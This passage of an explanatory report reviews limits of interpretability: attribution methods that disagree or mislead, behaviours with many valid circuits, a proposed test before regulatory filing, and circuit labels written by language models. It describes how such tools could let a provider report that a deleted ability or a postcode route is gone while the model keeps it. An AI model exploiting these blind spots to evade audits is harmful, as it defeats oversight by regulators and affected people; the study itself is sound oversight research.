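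$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would have 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as in the table. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are rich enough. Linear models aren't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them. If a lender uses only models in which more income can never lower the score, the theorem doesn't apply to the question of which direction income moves the score, but the applicant already knows that direction without an attribution.

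Bilodeau and colleagues tried in two ways to answer the objection that the theorem describes the worst case and that real networks aren't built to mislead. First, they took a family of very simple formulas with a randomly chosen coefficient and proved that, under their conditions, the attribution would have the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and compared what users would infer from the attributions with what the networks did when a feature changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, both on the direction of the effect and on whether the feature mattered much.

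Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because the questions were about small changes and these methods describe the model only near the input. On the image data, no method did much better than guessing. Gradients are provably reliable for small enough changes, but a refused applicant may need a large change to be accepted.

People do make the inferences that these results rule out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. They recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model on many changed inputs to answer it. In one of their examples, with ten features and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time, with no false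 alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this approach works best for narrow questions.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that scoring each feature separately fails even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves that scoring groups of features can succeed in cases where separate scores fail. For the loan model with baseline (0, 0), a group score would give 1 to income and tenure together, without suggesting that either produced half the result by itself.

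### High scores for irrelevant features

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares exact Shapley values with a test of relevance from logic-based explanation. The test finds the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

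Their example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. If 1 means "approve", an applicant with 0 on every feature is refused. The zeros on features 2, 3 and 4 guarantee that refusal whatever the value of feature 1. But if all 16 possible inputs are equally likely, feature 1 has the Shapley value largest in magnitude, at 0.1719, compared with −0.1198 for each of the others.

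An applicant who started with the largest score would try to change feature 1, which would rule out approval. Changing any one of the other three features would get the loan approved.

The score is large because three of the 16 inputs lead to approval, and all three have 0 for feature 1. Learning that feature 1 is 0 therefore doubles the chance of approval from 3/16 to 3/8. This is true of the model, and the positive sign means that feature 1 counted in the applicant's favour. Marques-Silva and Huang don't accept that the sign justifies the score, partly because they found other functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose score has the same sign.

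They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs, so this figure overstates how often the problem affects a single explanation. Across all pairs of function and input, it happens in about 10% of cases, and an irrelevant feature has the largest score in about 0.2%. A function picked at random from this list also may not resemble a credit model.

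*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, also describes relevant features that score exactly zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for functions with any number of yes-or-no features, but it doesn't establish how common they are.

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for explaining models, but this holds only if importance means helping to guarantee the output. Shapley values measure how much each feature moves the expected output on average, including for inputs very different from this applicant's, and the axioms don't require these two kinds of importance to match. But most people who see a feature listed as "most important" would probably take that to mean something closer to helping guarantee the output.

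### Different answers to different questions

Koenen and Wright argue that much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. They trained a neural network on simulated data in which the outcome was a sum of effects from four features. One feature had an average value of 2, and each extra unit added 1 to the outcome. If the network has learned the data perfectly, three methods give this feature different but correct scores when its value is 2. Plain gradients give 1, the effect of one more unit. Gradient × input gives 2, the feature's whole contribution compared with zero. Integrated gradients with an average case as the baseline gives 0, because the feature is at its average value.

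Krishna and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

Sarpong and Commey turn the same idea into a general principle. They list five choices that define an attribution: what it means for a feature to be missing, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the way the method generates altered inputs, and the quantity it passes back through the network. They hold that a disagreement between two methods tells us something about the model only to the extent that the methods share the first four of these. They also propose a short protocol for investigating a disagreement:

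1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and use the same units, such as words or whole sentences.
2. Compare their treatment of missing features and their baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ after these checks.

This protocol would prevent a lot of confusion. An analyst who followed it would see at step 2 that the opposite signs in the loan example come from SHAP's baseline and not from the model. But two methods that matched on all of these choices would be nearly the same method, so the principle comes close to ruling out real disagreements. It also leaves the overseer to work out which question they are asking, which the participants who chose SHAP for its theory don't seem to have done.

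Even when we know the question, we may not be able to answer it with any of these methods. For example, an applicant might ask whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that we can't always tell from a SHAP score, even a fully documented one.

### Agreement as evidence

If attribution methods can disagree without being faulty, their agreement might still be a good sign, as it was for the flu simulations that Durán and Formanek described.

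Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, showed that developers can train a network so that attribution methods agree more. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce its prediction errors. They added a penalty that grows as the scores from plain gradients and integrated gradients become less correlated. On a housing dataset, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty didn't include, rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell modestly (by less than two percentage points in one example), and the networks still predicted better than linear models.

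Only the model had changed. The attribution methods were the same, so a limitation in what a method measures would still be there when the scores matched.

The new models may have been easier to explain, though. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that they behaved more like linear models, for which most attribution methods work well. This can't be the only reason the methods agreed more, because another training technique made networks about as linear but barely improved agreement.

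They also tested whether the matching scores had become meaningless. They had no ground truth to compare the scores with, so they added random "junk" features to the data and counted how often one appeared among the five most important. For LIME on an electricity dataset, this happened in 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with the new training. Random rankings would have given over 98%, so the scores were clearly not random. But a method can avoid junk features and still rank the useful ones badly or mislead someone about the direction of their effects.

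A regulator who accepted agreement as proof of quality would give lenders a reason to train their models to produce it. Agreement is also weak evidence when the methods share a limitation. In the earlier table of three income models, SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly because, with one feature and the same baseline, both must equal the difference between two outputs. Both give 0.5 for the rising, falling and flat models, so neither shows the applicant how a small increase in income would change the output. Running each model again with income at 0.55 does show this, giving outputs of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.5.

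## Whether a behaviour has a single circuit

Two attribution methods can disagree and both be right, because they answer different questions. This seems less likely in circuit research, where researchers ask how one network carries out one behaviour and have fairly standard tests for an answer, such as whether the circuit gives the same outputs as the whole model. They tend to write as if only one circuit could pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) list well-known papers that set out to "discover the circuit" for a task, and ask whether anything guarantees that there is only one.

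In statistics, and in the sense borrowed here, an explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. For example, if an analyst knows only that two numbers add up to 10, the numbers aren't identifiable, and checking the sum again won't show which numbers they are.

Identifiability is different from stability under resampling. A noisy search can return a different circuit each time even if only one is valid, in which case more data should make the results converge. But a search can also return the same circuit every time when dozens of others would have passed the same tests, and more data won't reveal those alternatives.

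### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for them to check a large share of the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1, checks that they aren't both 1, and requires both conditions. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is 1, and requires either condition. Like the two ways of calculating the loan score earlier, these algorithms always give the same output but use different steps.

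In their first method, Méloux and colleagues found circuits and then looked for algorithms that matched them. They tried every way of deleting neurons and connections from a network, and ran each remaining circuit on its own. Eighty-five of these circuits got every answer right. For each one, they looked for logical steps that matched what the neurons did. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

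A neuron can have more than one interpretation because its activity is a continuous number, and the researcher has to choose the cut-off between "0" and "1". In another XOR network, one neuron was most active when both inputs were 0, less active when one of them was 1, and least active when both were 1. With a cut-off of 0.321, this neuron counts as 1 only when both inputs are 0, while with a cut-off of −0.003, it counts as 1 unless both inputs are 1. Each reading fits into a complete account of how the circuit computes XOR, and that one circuit had 24 such accounts.

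They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. They tested each match with a form of activation patching. Suppose a group of neurons is meant to represent the result of the step "not both". The researcher takes the group's values from a run on (1, 1), where "not both" is false, and pastes them into a run on (0, 1). In the algorithm, making "not both" false changes the output for (0, 1) from 1 to 0, so the network's output should also change to 0. A perfect match passes this test for every pair of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and, after removing redundant matches, found 159 perfect ones, including some for each algorithm, so passing every intervention test didn't show which algorithm the network was using.

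As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the variety. Among the 24 accounts of the circuit above, one amounts to "not both, and at least one" and another to "not both, and not both, and at least one", which few people would call rival theories. But the totals are also incomplete, because the experiments on network size left out circuits that used more than about 70% of the network.

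The implications for large models are less clear. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations for them, at least up to four functions, so a language model, which learns many tasks, might have fewer too. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but think that anyone who expects the problem of multiple valid circuits to go away at scale should show why it would.

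They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough to settle on one explanation, because simplicity didn't single one out in their experiments. It would also be odd to reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can find one and then search for another that avoids it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this by penalising reused connections. They worked mainly with GPT-2 on completing a short story with the name of the person who receives something. They found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. When run alone, with every other connection set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The circuits shared 96 connections, which is 4.1% of the distinct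 connections in the two combined. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.

After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Even without the penalty, the number was only 20.

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. If the model behaves roughly linearly near these inputs, its preference for one name is a sum of many small contributions from different connections. With thousands of numbers, many different subsets add up to nearly the same total, just as 5 + 3 and 6 + 2 both make 8. As long as the model prefers the right name by some margin, small differences between the totals don't change its answer.

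By the same argument, a stricter test should also leave fewer circuits. Chen and colleagues found some evidence of this when they ran a different search method with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

The two circuits are also not complete substitutes for each other. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first circuit's connections from the model, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained, but accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing. The few connections that both circuits use seem to matter a lot. A circuit of just three connections got 86.7% of the answers right, and a search that excluded those three never found a circuit above 80% for the whole task. But when the researchers split the task into its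 two sentence patterns and searched for a circuit for each, they found good circuits without the three connections. Whether a behaviour has indispensable connections can therefore depend on how broadly the researcher defines the behaviour.

### All the subsets of 12 neurons

A demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, led to a more exact test. A language model correctly answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. The model Goodfire used was too large for Yavuz's computer, so Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz could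 test them all.

The questions had two steps. To name the killer of the main character's father in *The Lion King*, a model has to work out that the main character is Simba and then that Scar killed Simba's father. Yavuz recorded the 12 neurons' values while the model answered only the first step, and pasted them in while it answered the full question. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the correct one. Doing the same with random neurons never had this effect.

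The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. It makes sense that an answer the model barely prefers is easier to overturn in several ways, but the pattern needs confirmation because Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

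Even if separate subsets of neurons can each change an answer, the model may still have only one way of producing it. For example, cutting either of two wires in a simple loop puts out the lamp, though there is only one circuit. The results also cover only the 12 neurons Yavuz selected, not other parts of the model that could have the same effect.

Another of Yavuz's experiments gives more reason to doubt the usual checks. A small model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons' individual effects added up to the group's effect, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on rephrased and new questions. Most readers would probably conclude that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

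Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with the values they had on other capital questions, and the answers hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activity whatever the country. The model depended on that constant signal, but there was no sign that the signal carried anything about the particular question.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. In their example from neuroscience, temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird soon sings again. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions downstream, so the loss of song is weak evidence of what the silenced region itself does.

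### Different circuits that do the same job

If researchers find different circuits for a task under different conditions, they may conclude that the model does the task in different ways. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. They gave the model a string of unrelated words in which a run of five words appeared twice, and the model had to supply the word that followed the run's first appearance. The task was always the same, but some strings used rarer words than others.

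Three ACDC searches for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed condition, repeated in five models from the Pythia family, produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had a mean overlap of only 0.37. An analyst who compared the lists of connections might well have concluded that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

But the circuits seemed to do the same job. Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. These extra connections improved accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with words from their own band. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions did nearly as well as the full circuits. When internal values were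 swapped between strings from different bands, those same models gave the answer that belonged to the swapped-in values at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both strings came from the same band.

Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialisation*. To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small networks to copy a word after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. Connections specific to one task did not help with the other, so the tests can distinguish two mechanisms when the difference is this clear. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to their subjects gave a similar result to the copying task.

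The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with the two rarer bands got 92.1% of answers right on the two more common bands, while circuits found with the common bands got 71.7% right on the rarer ones. The rare-word circuits probably did better because they were bigger. The experiments can't show whether the model has several spare routes or whether the search just keeps different dispensable connections each time.

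### Different circuits, different statements

Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst makes when searching for a circuit, such as the measure of success, the kind of corrupted prompt and the way of disabling a connection. The options, all from published software, gave 15,840 combinations for GPT-2 Small on the story task, but 52.3% of these produced no circuit that passed the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the 7,561 circuits that did pass into a statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV.

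As noted in the discussion of Annex IV, 73.2% of pairs of settings gave different statements. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to the early layers and to many parts of the model, and the next most common (28.5%) to the late layers and to few parts. A regulator who received both would have good reason to ask which was true.

Mahale also checked whether these were simply different circuits doing the same job, as Makou and colleagues would predict. Two circuits agree on an example if both get it right or both get it wrong, and on average this happened for 60% of examples. But some agreement is bound to occur by chance, so Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

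$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected from two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015 and concluded that the circuits were not the same mechanism described in different ways.

This seems too strong, because many of the circuits barely did the task. Accuracy ranged from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest. If "correct" means ranking the right name above the wrong one, as is usual for this task, then 51% is close to random guessing, and about a third of the circuits had only ten connections. Circuits whose answers are mostly random will agree only by chance, whatever mechanism the model uses. By contrast, every circuit in the four larger Pythia models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

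Kappa is also a poor test of whether two accurate circuits share a mechanism, because it depends heavily on whether their few mistakes fall on the same examples. Makou and colleagues reported that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the larger models. But those circuits were right about 88–96% of the time, and would agree on roughly 79–92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. On this measure, the two studies are closer than they look. The better evidence for a shared mechanism is that connections found in one condition helped in the others and that internal values could be swapped. Mahale reports no tests of that kind.

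Mahale's result about the statements doesn't depend on this dispute. If a provider has to say which layers carry out a behaviour, the answer can change with the settings even if every circuit does the same job. A regulator who sees one statement faces the same difficulty as if identifiability had failed, because another competent analyst could have filed a contradictory one. Strictly speaking, identifiability hasn't failed, since different settings amount to different criteria.

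Circuit size explains much of the contradiction, as Mahale acknowledges. Every circuit with 5,000 or more connections gave the same statement, which, judging by the numbers, must have been the one about early layers. The statement about late layers and few parts came from small circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the share of conflicting pairs fell to 27.1%. This average includes the largest circuits, which never conflicted. Their agreement isn't very informative, because random circuits of the same size touch every component of the model and also always give a single statement.

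Mahale found that 27% of pairs of circuits from a real search were in conflict, against 42% for random circuits of the same size, so the searches do find something. When size was free to vary, 59.4% of pairs still conflicted even after fixing the measure of success, the most influential of the seven choices. Changing the random seed, which selected the prompts, made almost no difference, so the conflicts came far more from analysts' decisions than from sampling noise. The study covers only one small model and one task, but Mahale has published a plan to repeat it on a second model.

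### A test before filing

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a circuit-based statement is consistent enough to file. The provider lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes a program that turns circuits into statements. It then runs all the combinations and counts the results. If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits give statement $c$, the share of the most common statement is

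$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}$$

The provider may file that statement at tolerance $\alpha$ if $\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$. It must also report how often pairs of settings disagreed, how many settings gave no circuit, and how much differences between groups of circuits, such as large and small ones, account for the overall figures.

Suppose the company that supplies the lender's language model gets 200 circuits from its list of settings, and 170 of them (85%) point to the late layers. The company could file the statement at a tolerance of 20% but not at 10%. In Mahale's study, the most common statement had a share of 41.1% and failed at every tolerance considered. Even the vaguest version for an affected person, which had only two possible wordings, reached 72.9%.

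The rule is attractive because the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. It also makes it harder for a provider to run many searches and file only the most convenient result.

Like other tests of stability, though, this test can't show that a statement depends on the model, so a regulator would still want results from a randomised copy. The provider also lists the settings and words the statements, so it could pass by leaving out awkward options or making the statements vague. Citations and published code would help a regulator notice this.

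### Can several explanations be good enough?

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that it doesn't matter whether a behaviour has a single circuit. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control what a model does, and several explanations can do that equally well. In one dispute they cite, some researchers warned that a method for editing a model's internal values could activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent how it works. Others replied that explanations from this method still let people predict and control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute ended once the goal of the explanation was clear.

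This is a good defence for an engineer who wants to stop a model from making a certain mistake. If editing some neurons stops the mistake and causes no new ones in testing, it hardly matters whether editing others would have worked. But the defence covers only the inputs that were tested. XOR has just four inputs, so explanations of it can be checked on all of them. Nobody can test a language model on every input, so two explanations that fit the tested prompts equally well may make different predictions about an untested one.

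Physics also has rival formulations. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions for every experiment, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. The comparison is too favourable to circuits, because two circuits may agree only on the task that researchers used to find them.

Hu and colleagues suggest a more promising reply, which is that an explanation can be stable at one level and unstable at another. They cite studies in which models of different sizes, or one model at different stages of training, used much the same algorithm but carried it out with different parts. In the copying task, too, the lists of connections varied a lot, but their shared core contained a known mechanism, in which some parts keep track of which word came before which, and others use this to find the earlier run and copy the word that followed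 it. "The model finds the earlier run and copies the next word" may therefore be a sound explanation even if no list of connections is. We can't assume this, though, because the algorithms in the XOR networks weren't unique either.

### Claims that need a unique explanation

Some claims can be true even if a behaviour has more than one circuit. "Changing these neurons changes the answer" is true if the experiment worked, even if changing other neurons would have done the same. "These connections are enough to do the task" is also safe, provided they were tested on the kind of input the overseer cares about.

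Uniqueness matters more when comparing circuits. Suppose an auditor finds one circuit for applications from women and a different one for applications from men. This doesn't prove that the lender's model treats the two groups differently, because the copying experiments show that a search can return different circuits when the model is doing the same thing. Before concluding that the model treats them differently, the auditor should check whether each circuit works on the other group's applications, and how much two circuits found for the same group differ.

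Claims that a model has lost an ability are also risky. A developer may delete a circuit for a dangerous ability and report that the ability is gone. If the model has another circuit for it, the ability may remain for some inputs, and testing the deleted circuit won't reveal this.

An overseer should be most careful when a provider uses a circuit to argue that something plays no part in a decision. Suppose the lender's model has two separate routes to a refusal, one that responds to a short job history and one that responds to certain postcodes. In the provider's test applications, everyone from those postcodes also has a short job history. Deleting the postcode route changes none of the test decisions, so the search discards it. The provider then truthfully reports that the remaining circuit reproduces every test decision and contains nothing about postcodes. The model will still refuse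 an applicant from one of those postcodes who has been in the same job for 20 years. To find the problem, an auditor would need to take applications with long job histories and change the postcode in each one to see whether the decision changes.

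## Circuit descriptions written by language models

The provider in that example reported that its circuit contained nothing about postcodes. Before a provider can report this, someone has to decide what each part of the circuit responds to, and researchers increasingly use language models for this. An overseer then receives a computed circuit with descriptions generated by a language model, and will probably understand only the descriptions.

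### From a model to a labelled diagram

The AI company Anthropic developed one of the best-known methods for producing such diagrams. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer.

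The method starts with a *replacement model*. Language models contain attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. A single neuron in an MLP layer often responds to many unrelated things, so Anthropic's researchers train a second network to imitate the MLP layers using millions of features, of which only a few are active at once. The imitation is rough. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts, although the test left out the easiest words.

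To study one prompt, the researchers patch the replacement model by adding correction terms for whatever the features miss and fixing the attention layers' behaviour at the values from the original model. The patched version then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but the corrections would force this match however poor the imitation was. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the two models may still reach the output by different mechanisms.

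A program then calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one. These contributions form an *attribution graph*, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The analyst prunes it by choosing how much influence to keep. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on a measure of completeness. The default setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70, and a stricter setting kept 27 and scored 0.58.

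Anyone with the same settings could repeat the calculation up to this point, but the next steps depend on a person's judgement. A researcher reads passages where a feature is active, writes a label such as "Texas", and merges related features into groups called *supernodes*. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable. They also grouped features differently depending on "the claim we are making about the mechanism". Such grouping helps illustrate a claim clearly, but the diagram then partly reflects what the researchers already suspected.

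The finished diagram for the Dallas prompt shows "Dallas" leading to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "Austin". It also shows a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues call such diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications" and treat them as hypotheses. To test this one, they suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, which weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

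This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate Texas step, especially because Lindsey and colleagues settled the labels and groups before they measured the effects. But the tests were coarse. They usually changed whole groups at once, and the researchers typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

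A graph sometimes leaves out the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that features on the text after "(B)" led to the answer "B", but not how the model selected 1945, because this happened in the attention layers that the method holds fixed. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, introduces a way to break down attention too.

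The labels can also be wrong. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, so the researchers could plot a feature's activity in Haiku for every one of them. The plots revealed many mistakes in labels they had written from text examples alone. They had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it responded only when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9. The text examples hadn't revealed this because those sums do end in 5. Nobody can draw a complete plot for a feature labelled "unstable employment", so a similar mistake in the lender's model could easily go unnoticed.

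### Scoring a label

Since a replacement model can have millions of features, researchers often use language models both to write labels and to score them. A common method, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, is *explainer–simulator scoring*. The explainer, a language model, reads passages in which each word is marked with the feature's activity, and writes a label. Another model, the simulator, gets the label and unmarked passages, and predicts the activity on each word. The score is the correlation between the real activity $a_i$ and the predicted activity $p_i$:

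$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activity, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Suppose a feature has the activity in the top row of this table on four words of the Dallas prompt, and a simulator makes the predictions below it:

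| | capital | state | Dallas | is | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0 | |
| Label "cities in Texas" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Label "the word Dallas" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Label "words about places" | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |

The descriptions "cities in Texas" and "the word Dallas" get the same score because the prompt mentions no other Texan city. Their scores would differ on a passage about Houston. "Words about places" is much vaguer but scores nearly as well.

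A high score shows that the label helps predict where a feature is active in passages like the ones tested. A different label might fit equally well, and the score doesn't show what the feature does to the model's answer. A high score also doesn't show that the model has learned anything, since Heap and colleagues found that labels for random networks often scored about as well as labels for trained ones.

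*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) automates the whole process for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons instead of learned features. For each neuron, it estimates how much each input word contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron promoted or suppressed each likely next word. It then groups neurons with similar profiles. Language models write and score one description of what activates each group and another of what the group does to the output, and a further model condenses the two into a short label. A person still chooses the threshold for keeping a neuron and the number of groups.

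For the Dallas prompt, Arora and colleagues had already sorted neurons into eight groups by hand in an earlier paper. They asked a human expert and their language models to describe these groups, and the simulator scored both sets of descriptions:

| Group | Inputs, human | Inputs, model | Outputs, human | Outputs, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
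| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The models scored about as well as the expert on inputs and much better on outputs. However, each of the models' descriptions was the highest-scoring of 20 attempts. An expert who could submit 20 versions and keep the best might have closed much of the gap. The simulator also makes its predictions on the same prompts that the explainer saw, so the score doesn't show how well a description would work on new text.

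Interventions are a harder test. On the Dallas prompt, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group that ADAG labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered that to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, as the label would suggest.

The labels were less dependable in a second experiment, which used a prompt that led Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills in 28% of its replies. Switching off the group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, as its label suggests. But switching off "medication safety deflection" reduced the rate to 0%, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%. A developer who trusted the last two labels would have kept a group that enabled the bad advice and removed one that held it back. Each figure comes from only 50 replies, but the differences are too large to be noise.

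### Automatic grouping

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026), Patel, Zhang and Hu use a simpler method. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, labels each feature using five passages and the words the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the labels into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one, while a researcher might need one to two hours.

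They tested the pipeline on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. It found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the relevant features were in the graph but the pipeline missed them. In the third, the pruned graph had no relevant features.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5 mini is also given the question and the studied model's likeliest answers. It could infer that Dallas is in Texas without any features, and then look for features that fit. Only one of the 100 graphs tested whether it would invent a Texas-like group when there were no such features, and in that case it didn't. Patel and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the groups. Suppressing them generally made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, so the groups did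 affect the studied model's answers. But on arithmetic, where the model's steps are harder to guess from the question, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. A language model read a description of a group and was asked to pick the five passages out of ten that activated the group's features. It got about 82% right for both kinds of group, against 55% for random groups. On a second test, it was asked to pick the one feature description in ten that belonged to the group, and it scored 81% for the automatic groups and 67% for the human ones. The second result may partly reflect a language model's consistency with its own wording, since the same model wrote the feature descriptions and sorted them.

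Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, judged groups of features by whether they could change a model's answer. Their program groups features by fixed rules, based on how the features respond to a handful of related prompts. For questions about cities in the 49 states other than Texas, they suppressed the features for the state in question and amplified those for Texas. The model switched its answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 states. It switched for 38 when they used Texas features that people had grouped by hand, and for none when they used random features.

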